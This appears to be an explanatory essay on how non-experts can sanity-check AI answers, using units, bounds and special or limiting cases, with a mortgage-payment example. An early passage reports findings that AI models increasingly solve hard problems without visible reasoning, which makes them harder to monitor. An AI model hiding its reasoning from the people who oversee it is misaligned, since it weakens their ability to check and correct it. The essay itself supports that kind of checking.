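# AI answers that non-experts can sanity-check

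## What a sanity check is and why a non-expert can use one

A sanity check is a test of an answer that takes much less work than producing the answer, and that some wrong answers fail. Engineers and accountants routinely test their own results this way, for example by checking whether the units agree or whether the total on an invoice exceeds its largest item. An AI system can include a sanity check with its answer for a lay reader to carry out. A lay reader here is someone who can read the answer and do simple arithmetic but could not have produced the answer.

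People now ask AI models many questions that they could not answer themselves. Even specialists can be in this position, as the title of Markianos's October 2026 article, *AI is solving math problems faster than humans can understand the solutions*, suggests. Reading a model's working is also becoming a weaker safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, found that they now solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, one of several trends discussed in its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A sanity check tests the answer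 itself, so a reader can use one even when the model shows no working.

### The parts of a check

Suppose a model reports that 47 × 83 = 3,904. A reader who multiplies only the last digits of the two factors gets 7 × 3 = 21, so the product has to end in 1. The reported answer ends in 4, so it is wrong. (The product is 3,901.)

Every sanity check has the same three parts as this one. The first is something the reader derives from the answer, here its last digit. The second is an anchor, something the reader already knows, here 7 × 3 = 21 and the school rule about last digits. The third is a comparison of the two, which must be able to fail.

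The anchor has to come from somewhere other than the answer. Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sensemaking of physics equations* that someone judging whether a formula is right needs an expectation about the situation "obtained independently of the expression under scrutiny". This takes some care with AI answers, because the same model writes both the answer and the check. If a model gives a loan payment of £10,000 a month and adds that payments on such loans usually run from £9,000 to £11,000, the range may share whatever mistake produced the number. The model may suggest a useful fact for comparison, but it can serve as an anchor only if the reader already knows it. Asking the model to repeat its calculation is a poor check for the same reason. A second run may expose a random slip, but it will usually repeat a misunderstanding.

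A sham check is text that looks like a check but would pass whatever the answer was. For example, "Doubling 3,904 gives 7,808, and half of 7,808 is 3,904" is correct arithmetic, but doubling and then halving any number returns that number, so this doesn't test whether 3,904 is the right answer.

### Why checking can cost less than solving

Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes longer than checking the answer. Someone working by hand would try dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, and would succeed on the twenty-fourth attempt, with 89. Someone given the answer "89 and 97" can confirm it with one multiplication. As the numbers grow, the multiplication gets only a little longer, while the list of candidate divisors gets enormously longer.

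Computer scientists have turned this gap into a way of designing software. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that delivers each output with a "witness", an easily verified proof that this particular output is correct. The paper's opening example concerns networks, but it can be restated as a seating problem. A host with two tables wants to separate every pair of guests who have quarrelled. If a program reports that this is possible, the witness is a seating plan, and the host goes through the list of quarrels to check that each pair is at different tables. If the program reports that it is impossible, the witness is a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. The host can go round the ring assigning guests to alternate tables and will find that the last guest lands at the same table as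 the first, with whom they have also quarrelled.

The host only needs to understand why such a ring rules out every seating plan. They don't need to know how the program found the ring, or that every impossible guest list contains one, which is true but takes a proof. McConnell and colleagues stress that the program may use methods beyond the user's competence, but that an easily checked witness is not enough if the user cannot see why it proves the answer correct.

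A sanity check usually proves less than a witness does. A valid witness proves the answer right, whereas the last-digit test only rules some answers out, and both 3,901 and 3,911 would pass it. Partial tests like this are very old. The same paper traces them back to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra described one for multiplication.

Some questions also have no quick check, and others have one for only one of the possible answers. A line drawn through a maze from entrance to exit shows that a route exists, but a line that runs into a wall does not show that there is no route. For other questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no quick test available on the day of the decision can confirm the prediction.

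### A worked example: the payment on a mortgage

The sections on checks all use one question. A borrower takes out a £200,000 mortgage, to be repaid in equal monthly instalments over 25 years, at an interest rate of 5% a year. What is the monthly payment? The standard formula is

M = P·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where

- M is the monthly payment;
- P is the principal, the amount borrowed: 200,000;
- r is the monthly interest rate, written as a fraction: 0.05/12, or about 0.004167;
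- n is the number of monthly payments: 25 × 12 = 300.

We can derive the formula by tracking the debt month by month. Each month, the lender adds interest of r times the remaining debt, and the borrower pays M. After one month the debt is P(1 + r) − M. After two months it is (P(1 + r) − M)(1 + r) − M. If the debt reaches zero after n months, then P(1 + r)^n = M((1 + r)^n − 1)/r, and solving for M gives the formula above.

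One month's interest on the whole loan, P·r, is £833.33. The term (1 + r)^−n is about 0.28725, so the denominator is 0.71275 and M is £1,169.18. A lay reader with a scientific calculator could repeat these steps but would have no way of knowing whether the formula was the right one.

Later sections try their checks on four faulty answers to the question.

- **(A) £10,000.** The model has used the yearly rate as a monthly one, putting r = 0.05 into the formula while keeping n at 300. At 5% a month the interest alone is £10,000, and after 300 months the formula adds less than a penny to it.
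- **(B) £1,500.** The model has charged interest on the full loan throughout. Interest of £10,000 a year for 25 years is £250,000; adding the £200,000 loan and dividing by 300 gives £1,500. This ignores the fact that the debt shrinks as the borrower repays it.
- **(C) £1,074.** The model has used 30 years in place of 25, so that n = 360. The formula and the arithmetic are both right, but they answer a different borrower's question.
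- **(D) £1,169, offered as the payment for all 25 years,** when the user's rate is fixed for only two. The number is correct for as long as the rate stays at 5%. If the rate rose to 7% after two years, the borrower would still owe about £191,500, and the payment for the remaining 23 years would be about £1,398.

An online mortgage calculator would immediately reveal the errors in (A) and (B), and anyone who has a trustworthy one should probably use it. But a calculator works the answer out again, which is possible only if someone has already built a tool for the question and the reader knows what to enter. A reader who copies the 30 years from answer (C) into the calculator will get £1,074 and think this confirms the answer.

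### Explanations, citations and confidence scores

AI answers often come with material meant to support them, which can look like a check. The most common kind is an explanation. A model that gave answer (B) could explain in full that it multiplied £10,000 of yearly interest by 25, added the loan, and divided by 300. Each step is correct arithmetic, and the account of the method is honest. A reader could agree with every line and still accept a payment that is £331 too high, because the explanation doesn't point them to any fact that the payment would contradict.

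Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make decisions with AI advice only to the extent that they let a person verify the advice. They think it largely doesn't matter whether the explanation faithfully describes the system's own reasoning. Their main example is a maze. A person told only that a route exists must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also highlights the route, the person can trace it in seconds and has to solve the maze only if the route is faulty. By contrast, when a system judges whether a review is positive and highlights the words that weighed most in its decision, it shows something about its process but hardly helps the reader tell whether the judgement is right.

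To support this, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them the explanation made verification possible, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so it is unclear whether the explanation helped. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, from studies already published, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that deliberately varied verifiability. The results also concern several kinds of explanation, rather than sanity checks as defined here.

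A citation comes closer to a sanity check, since it can give the reader something trusted to check the answer against. If the question is a plain matter of fact and the model quotes the relevant sentence from a source the reader trusts, reading that sentence verifies the answer. Many people already do something like this. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three quarters of the Americans who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time, and it lists comparing with other online sources as one of their methods. A citation helps less with a calculation. A link to a bank's page about mortgages may support the formula, but it doesn't show whether the model put a monthly or a yearly rate into it.

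A confidence score gives the reader nothing to compare. Suppose a model's scores are as accurate as they can be, so that 95% of the answers it labels "95% confident" are right. Five in every hundred are still wrong, and the reader can't tell which five from the score because all hundred have the same label. The score may help a reader decide which answers to check, but it can't replace the check.

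### What a check has to do

A check should pass right answers and fail wrong ones. The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan built both requirements into their definition of a program checker. As Mori and Itoh summarise it in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, the checker outputs, with high probability, "correct" when the program is correct and "incorrect" when it is not. Theorists call these two properties completeness and soundness. A sanity check keeps completeness but relaxes soundness, since it need only fail some of the wrong answers. A check's performance depends on its detection rate, the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong, and its false-alarm rate, the share of right answers it marks as wrong.

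Neither number means much without the other. Suppose someone tests the answers against the false belief that a borrower never repays more than one and a half times the loan, which here would be £300,000. Over 300 months, answer (A) comes to £3,000,000, answer (B) to £450,000 and answer (C) to about £322,000, so the test rejects all three. But it also rejects the correct payment, which comes to about £350,750, and a check that rejects everything is useless. Checking only that the payment is a positive number of pounds has the opposite fault, because it raises no false alarms but lets all four faulty answers through.

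False alarms can also occur when the anchor is sound. McConnell and colleagues note that when a check fails, the output may be wrong or only the witness may be, and that the user should reject the output in either case. Similarly, a language model may calculate the payment correctly but make a mistake in the check it writes underneath. The reader cannot tell from the failure alone whether the payment or the check is wrong, so the failure is a reason only to stop and look further.

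A wrong answer can still pass a check, as Hofmann and colleagues illustrate with the pendulum. The time a simple pendulum takes to swing there and back is T = 2π√(l/g), where l is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Bodies of every mass fall with the same acceleration, so the mass of the bob should make no difference, and a longer pendulum should swing more slowly. The formula passes both checks, but so would one with 3 or 50 in place of 2π, so a reader who ran only these checks could not tell which formula was right.

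## Checking the kind and size of a number: units and bounds

The easiest things to test about a number are its kind and its size. The payment on a 25-year mortgage has to be an amount of money per month, rather than per year or in total. It also has to be big enough to clear the debt in 25 years, but not long before then. A reader can test both without knowing where the mortgage formula comes from.

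### Dimensions and units

A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, time or money. A unit is a standard amount of that kind, such as a metre, a month or a pound. Changing the unit changes the number but not the dimension. For example, 3 centimetres and 1.18 inches are the same length.

In a valid equation, both sides must have the same dimension. Redish (2020) explains why in *Using math in physics*, with an equation that sets a distance of 3 centimetres equal to a time of 3 seconds. The numbers match only because of the choice of units. In inches and minutes, they become 1.18 and 0.05. By contrast, "1 inch = 2.54 centimetres" is true even though the numbers differ, because both sides describe the same length. The rule also covers addition, so a distance cannot be added to a time. Multiplication and division can combine different dimensions, and often produce a new kind of quantity.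 For example, dividing metres by seconds gives a speed in metres per second.

The pendulum formula, T = 2π√(l/g), passes this check. The length l is in metres (m), and the acceleration g is in m/s². Dividing m by m/s² leaves s², and the square root of that is s, which is right for a time. If a model wrote 2π√(g/l) instead, the units under the root would be 1/s², and the result would be in "per second", which measures how often something happens rather than how long it takes. A reader who knows what the letters stand for can therefore reject the formula without knowing any theory of pendulums.

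A units check would miss a lost 2π in the formula for a pendulum's period, 2π√(l/g). Pure numbers have no units, as Hofmann and colleagues point out, so √(l/g) also comes out in seconds. For a pendulum one metre long, the correct formula gives about 2 seconds, and the one without 2π gives about 0.3. The missing number can be much bigger than 2π. In *Planck-scale physics*, Meschini (2006) gives an example from heat radiation in which a formula with the right units but no numerical factor gives an energy 163 times too small.

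### Following the word "per" through a calculation

In the mortgage formula, P·r multiplies the amount borrowed by the interest rate. With a monthly rate, this is £200,000 × 0.004167 per month, or £833 per month. Faulty answer (A) used the yearly rate, which gives £200,000 × 0.05 per year, or £10,000 per year. The user asked for pounds per month, so the units are wrong. Dividing by the formula's denominator doesn't correct them, because the denominator is a pure number.

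The denominator still depends on the choice of units, because r has to be the interest rate for one period and n has to count periods of the same length. A yearly rate is fine if n is in years. Putting r = 0.05 and n = 25 into the formula gives £14,190 per year, or about £1,183 per month. That is only £13 too high, because the calculation is now based on a single payment at the end of each year. Answer (A) was far off because it combined a yearly rate with a count of months.

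A lay reader can do the same check without symbols, by following the word "per":

1. After each number, write what it measures, including any "per".
2. When multiplying, cancel each unit against a matching "per". For example, £10,000 per year × 25 years = £250,000.
3. Add or subtract only amounts of the same kind.
4. Compare the "per" that is left at the end with the one in the question.

Suppose a heater uses 2 units of electricity per hour and runs for 3 hours per day, and electricity costs 30p per unit. Two units per hour times 3 hours per day is 6 units per day, which costs £1.80 per day. If a model answered £1.80 per month, a reader could catch the mistake by following the units, because the calculation gives a cost per day.

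In *Dimensional Analysis* (1922), the physicist Percy Bridgman recommended much the same procedure for converting units. To turn 88 feet per second into miles per hour, he replaced "foot" with 1/5280 of a mile and "second" with 1/3600 of an hour, which gives 88 × 3600/5280, or 60 miles per hour. He called this the simplest and most reliable way he knew to change units.

Unlike most sanity checks, a unit check requires some of the working, because a wrong answer such as "£10,000 a month" can still have the right unit. The model has to show the multiplication with its units, which takes about a line. Even then, a model that treats a yearly rate as monthly may well write "5% per month", and all the units will agree. The reader can catch this error only by comparing the label with the mortgage offer, where the rate is 5% a year.

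The other three faulty answers pass. The working behind (B) has the right units at every step. Answer (C) gives the wrong number of months, but months are the right unit. Answer (D) goes wrong only when the rate changes.

### Unit errors in practice

In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of mixed units. One ground program gave the push from the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds, and another read the figures as newton-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' figures were too small by that factor. Redish mentions the accident as a warning against leaving the unit off a number. To catch the error, someone had to see the units themselves or notice that the figures were the wrong size. Checking dimensions alone would not have helped, because both units measure the same kind of quantity.

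Some language models make similar mistakes. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave simple word problems to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each problem came in two versions. The original might give a length as 2 metres and the converted version as 200 centimetres, but both asked for the answer in metres. Across 1,000 pairs, Mistral Small 4 got 98% of the original problems right and 69.9% of the converted ones. Of its 301 wrong answers on the converted problems, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. The other four models' scores fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. Errors like Mistral's also pass a check on dimensions, since centimetres and metres are both lengths, but an answer 100 times too big is often easy to spot from its size.

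One possible reason for such errors is that models don't always convert units. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studied models that had to say briefly which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. A rough rule based on the gap between the numbers and the gap between the units fitted their choices better than exact conversion did, and they were less accurate when the two quantities were close. The paper did not test models that reason at length before answering.

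Models can also miss unit errors in their own reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), researchers planted faulty unit conversions in the middle of step-by-step solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large mostly recovered, but some other models, including GPT-4o mini, carried the faulty value through to the final answer. Models often went back and checked when the planted error was arithmetic, but they often continued past unit errors without comment.

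On harder problems, unit errors seem to be a small share of all errors. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a set of condensed matter physics problems, includes error counts by type for 17 models. Each model made 0 to 6 unit or dimensional errors, compared with 221 to 430 errors of concept, mathematics or logic. A unit check might catch some of these other errors too, because a model that starts from the wrong concept may write a formula whose units don't match, but it would probably miss most of them.

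### Does a unit check need an expert?

Bridgman might have doubted that lay readers could use dimensional analysis. He warned that applying it properly takes "a considerable background of physical experience". One of his examples is a small drop of liquid, free of gravity, that wobbles in and out of a spherical shape. To find how long a wobble takes, he lists the quantities that matter: the liquid's surface tension s, its density d and the drop's radius r. Only one combination of these has the units of time, so the answer must be a constant times √(d·r³/s).

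The formula is correct only because the list of quantities was correct. Bridgman left out viscosity, the liquid's resistance to flow, because, he says, people with experience of liquids know when it makes too little difference to matter. Someone without that experience could easily choose the wrong list and never find out. In Meschini's example, a physicist who has never heard of Planck's constant, the basic constant of quantum theory, tries to work out the radius of a hydrogen atom. They might reasonably use the electron's charge and mass and the constants of electricity and magnetism. These combine to give a length, but it is about 1,500 times too small.

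In both examples, the physicist is deriving a formula, and choosing the list takes experience. A reader who gets a finished formula from a model only has to find the units of each symbol and see whether the two sides agree. Hofmann and colleagues likewise say the check requires only the dimensions of the quantities and constants involved. Bridgman's book reprints an 1889 remark by the physicist Arthur Rücker that dimensions may serve to test whether the two sides of an equation are correct.

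I think this reply works for running the check, but not for knowing what it has missed.

Meschini's wrong formula for the atom gives a length, so a reader who checked its units would accept it. Only someone with the experience Bridgman had in mind would notice that Planck's constant is missing.

The reader also has to know the units. Hofmann and colleagues report that students learn this check fairly early and reliably but struggle to recall the dimensions of particular quantities. Physicists in their survey thought the check was easier for students than limiting cases. Redish, who taught it to life sciences students, reports that they have a lot of trouble with it. Eichenlaub and Redish (2018) are more hopeful in *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving*. They interviewed students in a physics course for the life sciences and prompted them to think about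 dimensions or extreme cases. The students then used these strategies to make sense of equations, and sometimes applied them to new problems without being prompted. The study was exploratory, and people taking a physics course are not lay readers. Still, most people should have little difficulty with pounds and months. For something like surface tension, the model can state the units and the reader can look them up.

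Unit checks can also raise false alarms, because many rules of thumb leave out the unit of a number. To estimate how far away a storm is in kilometres, people count the seconds between the lightning and the thunder and divide by three. The three means "three seconds per kilometre", but without that unit the rule seems to turn a time into a distance. Bridgman gives a similar example, a formula for the height of the tide that works only in feet and hours, and shows that giving the constants units always fixes such a formula. So when the units don't match, the reader should first check whether a number is missing its unit.

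### Bounds on the mortgage payment

A bound is a value that the right answer must lie above or below. A good way to find a bound is to replace the problem with an easier one whose answer is clearly too low or too high.

The interest alone gives a lower bound. In the first month it is 5% of £200,000 divided by 12, or £833. A borrower who paid only this much every month would still owe £200,000 after 25 years, so the real payment must be higher.

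For an upper bound, suppose the lender charged interest on the full £200,000 every month, however much the borrower had repaid. The borrower would then pay £833 a month in interest plus £667 of the loan itself (£200,000 divided by 300 months), or £1,500 in total. In reality the interest falls as the debt shrinks, so the payment must be less than £1,500. Paying £1,500 a month would clear the debt in a little over 16 years.

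Answer (A), £10,000, is far above the upper bound. Answers (C), £1,074, and (D), £1,169, both pass. Answer (B) is exactly £1,500 because the model that gave it calculated interest on the full loan throughout, which solves the easier problem instead of the real one. (B) fails the check because the payment must be less than £1,500, but a reader told only that the answer should be "between £833 and £1,500" may let it through. A model that writes this check should give the bound as "less than £1,500, because the debt shrinks as you repay it".

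The correct payment is £1,169, so the bounds of £833 and £1,500 catch an error only if it makes the answer less than about 0.71 times or more than about 1.28 times the correct one. A misplaced decimal point would put the answer well outside this range. But a model that used 7.5% as the interest rate by mistake would give £1,478, which passes.

The range also depends on the loan. If the borrower repaid the same £200,000 over five years, the payment would be £3,774 and the bounds would be £833 and £4,167. The upper bound would rule out any answer more than about 10% too high, but the lower bound would rule out only answers below 22% of the correct payment.

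We can raise the lower bound with a little more thought. In the first month, only £336 of the correct payment goes towards the loan itself, about half of the equal share of £667. Because repayment starts slowly, the debt stays higher than if it fell by the same amount every month. The average debt is therefore more than half the loan, and the average monthly interest is more than £417, half of the first month's £833. Adding the £667 share gives a lower bound of about £1,083. Answer (C) now fails because it is £9 below this bound. But this argument is longer, and most people would find it less obvious than the fact that a payment must cover the interest.

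A right answer can't fall outside bounds like these as long as their assumptions hold, which here are a fixed rate, equal payments and a debt that reaches zero at the end. On an interest-only mortgage, where the borrower repays the whole loan at the end, the correct payment is exactly £833 and the check would reject it. A payment that includes insurance or fees could exceed the upper bound.

### Orders of magnitude and anchors

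Many questions have no neat bound, but a rough estimate may be enough to check the answer. An order-of-magnitude estimate aims only for the nearest power of ten. The reader compares the answer with this estimate and rejects the answer if they differ wildly.

Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with sunlight. The Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, which has spread over a sphere with a radius of 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres by the time it reaches the Earth. Dividing the power by the sphere's area gives about 1,400 watts per square metre. Few people can judge the first two numbers, but the result is roughly the power of one toaster per square metre. Solar panels provide a second check. A two-square-metre panel that converts 20% of the sunlight should deliver a few hundred watts, and the panels on sale are rated at about 400. The calculation ignores the atmosphere, which absorbs or scatters about a quarter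 of the light, but this doesn't change the order of magnitude.

For the mortgage, the anchor might be the borrower's rent, their monthly pay or a friend's payment on a similar loan. Answer (A) is more than eight times the correct payment and would look absurd next to most people's pay, but answers (B) and (C) would look normal. A reader who accepts anything within a factor of about three would accept every payment from roughly £370 to £3,700.

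Order-of-magnitude checks are therefore much coarser than the bounds and depend on how good the anchor is. A borrower who remembers paying about £750 a month on the same loan when the rate was 1% may wrongly reject £1,169. A reader without an anchor can sometimes build one from other facts. For example, a reader who knows that light travels 300,000 kilometres a second and takes about eight minutes to reach us from the Sun can work out the Sun's distance. People also don't always use the anchors they have, as experiments with calculators rigged to give wrong answers have shown.

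### Anchors and ranges from the model

Recent tests suggest that many models are poor at estimating quantities and setting ranges, so readers who have no figure of their own for comparison may be misled if they rely on a range the model supplies.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. Depending on the model, answers were within a factor of about three of the truth on 12% to 34% of the questions and off by a factor of more than 100 on 30% to 63%. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

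Asking the same model several times helps little, although averaging many people's guesses often works. Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically cut the error by only 1.7%. The cut would have been 74% to 79% if the errors had been independent and as likely to be too high as too low, but a model that overestimated a quantity once usually did so every time. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, so a second model is not an independent source of anchors. The correlation was 0.60 to 0.69 even after allowing for the models' shared trouble with small and large numbers.

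Agreement between models is also little reassurance. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had groups of five copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own, the spread of the answers fell by 93%, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The models were fairly small and had extended reasoning switched off, so the strongest current models may well do better.

Models also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked models for ranges that were 99% certain to contain the answer to a Fermi problem, and on average only about 65% of them did. Asking for more certainty hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% certainty and 64% of the time when it was asked for 99%. The researchers fixed this by measuring how far the ranges missed on questions with known answers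 and widening new ones to match. A developer could do the same, but a reader with a single question would have no known answers to measure against.

Stronger models have the same fault, at least in forecasting. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the true value 79.1% of the time. For most models, the ranges contained the true value more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. Newer models generally did better, and forecasting is harder than judging a mortgage payment, so these figures may overstate the problem for everyday questions.

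Even a very wide range can miss the true value. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which eight models predicted how well various algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the true ones, but for seven of the eight models, they contained fewer of the true results than randomly chosen ranges did.

A reader who used ranges like Gemini's as checks would reject about one right answer in five. In practice, a more common problem is probably that the model builds its range around its own wrong answer, so the wrong answer passes.

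The mortgage bounds avoid both problems, because the reader can see where they come from and can calculate them from the loan, the rate and the term. Those three numbers have to come from the reader's paperwork. A model that gave answer (C) because it assumed a 30-year term might use 30 years in the check as well. The equal share of the loan would then be £556 instead of £667, the narrower lower bound would drop from £1,083 to about £972, and (C)'s £1,074 would pass. If the model writes out "£200,000 ÷ 360 months", the reader might notice that 25 years is 300 months.

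## Checking by putting in values: simple cases, limits and substitution

Units and bounds test a single number. A formula covers every possible loan, so a reader can test it on a loan whose payment is obvious. A reader can also put the final answer back into the original problem and check that it does what the question required. For the mortgage, that means checking that the payment clears the debt in 25 years.

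### Special cases

A special case is a value at which the reader already knows the result. *Prompting Special-Case Analysis in Classical Mechanics*, a project on how physics students use such cases, describes two steps. The student first narrows the problem to a case they can solve or guess, then uses it to judge the answer or learn something about the problem.

For the mortgage, the obvious case is a loan without interest. The borrower repays £200,000 in 300 equal parts, so the payment must be £666.67. Entering a rate of zero into M = P·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) gives an error because the top and bottom of the fraction both become zero, but the formula is fine. A very low rate avoids the problem. At 0.01% a year the payment is £667.50, and it gets closer to £666.67 as the rate falls.

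Checking special cases can catch mistakes that a units check misses. Hofmann and colleagues use the example of an object sliding down a slope. Its acceleration is a = g(sin α − μ cos α), where α is the angle of the slope, μ is a number that measures friction, and g is the acceleration of a freely falling object. At 90° the slope is a vertical wall. Nothing presses the object against the wall, so it should fall freely, with acceleration g. The formula gives this result, because the sine of 90° is 1 and the cosine is 0. If a model had swapped the sine and the cosine, the result would be −μg, meaning the object accelerates up the wall. If the model had put a stray 2 in front, the result would be 2g. A units check would miss both mistakes, because sines, cosines, μ and 2 have no units.

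The reader can also set two quantities equal. Two masses hanging from the ends of a string over a pulley accelerate at g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂). This is zero when the masses are equal, which fits the fact that equal weights balance. Most lay readers know that fact, though few could derive the formula.

### Limiting cases

A limiting case is what a formula tends to as one quantity becomes very small or very large. Often no real system could reach it. Nobody offers an endless mortgage, but its payment is easy to work out, because the borrower would pay only the monthly interest of £833 for ever. In the formula, (1 + r)^−n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which leaves P·r, or £833. A reader with a calculator can check that the payment approaches this value, falling from £1,169 for a 25-year loan to £908 for 50 years and £839 for 100 years.

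This limit exposes the mistake in answer (A), where the model used the yearly rate as a monthly one. At that rate, an endless loan would cost £10,000 a month, which is a whole year's interest. The no-interest case doesn't reveal this mistake, because a rate of zero is the same per month as per year. But it can expose the mistake in answer (C), where the model used 30 years instead of 25. Without interest, the model's figures give £200,000 ÷ 360, or £556 a month, and a borrower who knows the term is 25 years will expect £667.

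Some formulas can be checked in both a simple case and a limit. Hofmann and colleagues give the speed of an object falling through air at time t as v = gτ + (v₀ − gτ)e^(−t/τ), where v₀ is the starting speed and τ is a time that depends on the object's mass and the drag. At t = 0 the last term is v₀ − gτ, so the formula gives the starting speed. As t grows, that term approaches zero and the speed approaches gτ, whatever the starting speed. This makes sense because drag increases with speed, and the speed stops changing when drag balances the weight.

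Physicists often check a formula by comparing its limit with another formula they already know. Eichenlaub and Redish quote several who point out that the Yukawa potential, q·e^(−mr)/r, becomes the Coulomb potential of the ordinary electric force, q/r, as m goes to zero. Lay readers wouldn't know either formula, so they need a limit they can check against everyday experience. An example from Hofmann and colleagues, a street light hanging from two cables, has such a limit. The force on each cable is mg/(2 cos α), where mg is the weight of the light and α is the cable's angle from the vertical. When the cables hang straight down, each carries half the weight. At 75° each pulls with about twice the weight, and as the cables approach the horizontal the force grows without bound. Anyone who has tried to pull a loaded washing line straight will find this believable.

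### A wrong formula that passes three cases

The formula behind answer (B) is P/n + P·r, an equal share of the loan plus a month's interest on the full amount. It gives the right payment for a loan without interest, an endless loan, and a loan repaid in a single payment after one month.

| £200,000 loan | Correct payment | Formula behind (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 payments, no interest | £667 | £667 |
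| Endless, 5% a year | £833 | £833 |
| 1 payment, 5% a year | £200,833 | £200,833 |
| 2 payments, 5% a year | £100,625 | £100,833 |
| 12 payments, 5% a year | £17,121 | £17,500 |
| 300 payments, 5% a year | £1,169 | £1,500 |

The mistake in (B) is ignoring that the debt shrinks while the lender is still charging interest. Without interest, the shrinking doesn't affect the cost. On an endless loan the debt never shrinks, and on a loan with one payment it stays at its full size until the end. The mistake has no effect in any of these three cases, so a reader could check them all and be no closer to finding it.

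A useful test case is simple enough for the reader to work out but still contains the part of the problem that is easy to get wrong. For a loan, the smallest such case has two payments, and round numbers make the error easy to see. Suppose someone borrows £100 at 10% a month and repays it in two equal monthly payments. The formula behind (B) gives a payment of £50 + £10 = £60. After a month the debt has grown to £110, and the first payment reduces it to £50. Interest in the second month is £5, so the borrower owes £55 but would pay £60. The correct equal payment is £57.62.

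Many other cases are valid but reveal little or nothing. Hofmann and colleagues point out that setting the slope to 27° yields a number, but nobody knows what the acceleration at 27° should be unless they measure it or already trust the formula. Letting gravity become infinitely strong in the formula for the falling object gives an infinite final speed, which is plausible but reveals little about whether the rest of the formula is right. *Evaluation*, a marking scheme for physics students, treats choosing a case as a skill in itself. Students get the top grade only for the most informative case, and a lower one if their case is relevant but another would have been more informative.

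A units check follows much the same routine every time, but there is no routine for picking a case. According to Hofmann and colleagues, White and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper on limiting cases that this is a strength, because it lets physicists adapt the method to each problem. This flexibility helps lay readers less, because they can't easily tell which part of an unfamiliar problem is difficult. The model can suggest a case, but if it mistakenly calculates interest on the full loan throughout, nothing in particular would lead it to suggest a loan with two payments.

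The reader also needs the formula itself. Asking the model "What would the payment be with no interest?" is a weaker check, because the model may just divide £200,000 by 300 and get £667, whatever formula it used for the real loan.

### Do students use these checks?

The research on special and limiting cases mostly concerns physics students checking their own work, so it is only indirect evidence about lay readers checking a model's answers.

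Physics teachers think highly of these checks. Hofmann and colleagues surveyed 31 people at one university's physics faculty, from doctoral candidates to professors, about five kinds of check, including units, special cases and limiting cases. Their answers, rescaled to run from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement), averaged 0.86 for the statement that the checks are an indispensable tool for physicists and 0.74 for the statement that they play a role in the respondent's own research.

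When asked whether each check causes students difficulty, the physicists gave limiting cases an average score of 0.51 and units 0.30, the only significant difference between any two checks (p = 0.03). Since 0.51 is only the middle of the scale, this suggests that limiting cases are harder than units, but not that they are very hard. The survey also recorded the opinions of a few teachers at one university and did not measure how well students did.

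Students rarely seem to think of special cases by themselves. For *Surprise! students don't do special-case analysis when unaware of it* (2018), Lenz, Emigh and Gire interviewed 11 students in introductory physics courses. Six were taking a course whose homework instructions specifically suggested checking special cases. None of the 11 used a special case in the interview, and none knew the strategy. *Students' lack of awareness surrounding special-case analysis*, by Lenz and Gire, describes interviews with the same mix of students and adds that the researchers had designed one question to encourage a special case. When asked later whether they knew what a special or limiting case was, nine students had no memory of the idea and two thought it sounded familiar. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that general advice, such as a model ending its answers with "try a simple case",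 would probably have little effect.

When students do run a special case, they don't always compare the result with anything independent. In *Student Application of Special-Case Analysis for Physics Sense-Making*, Hahn, Emigh and colleagues found that some students reasoned much as experts do, while others defended the result by appealing to their "correct mathematics", which the special case was supposed to test. In *An Investigation of Students' Use and Understanding of Evaluation Strategies*, Akinyemi (2021) found that first-year students focused on the computation, whereas third-year students also examined whether the equation described the physical world accurately.

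People who set out to check a limiting case can also end up checking only a trend, which is a weaker test. Hofmann and colleagues report from their own earlier study that some students described only how one quantity rises or falls with another and never examined an extreme value. For a mortgage, this would mean observing that a higher interest rate gives a higher payment, which is true of both the correct formula and the one behind (B).

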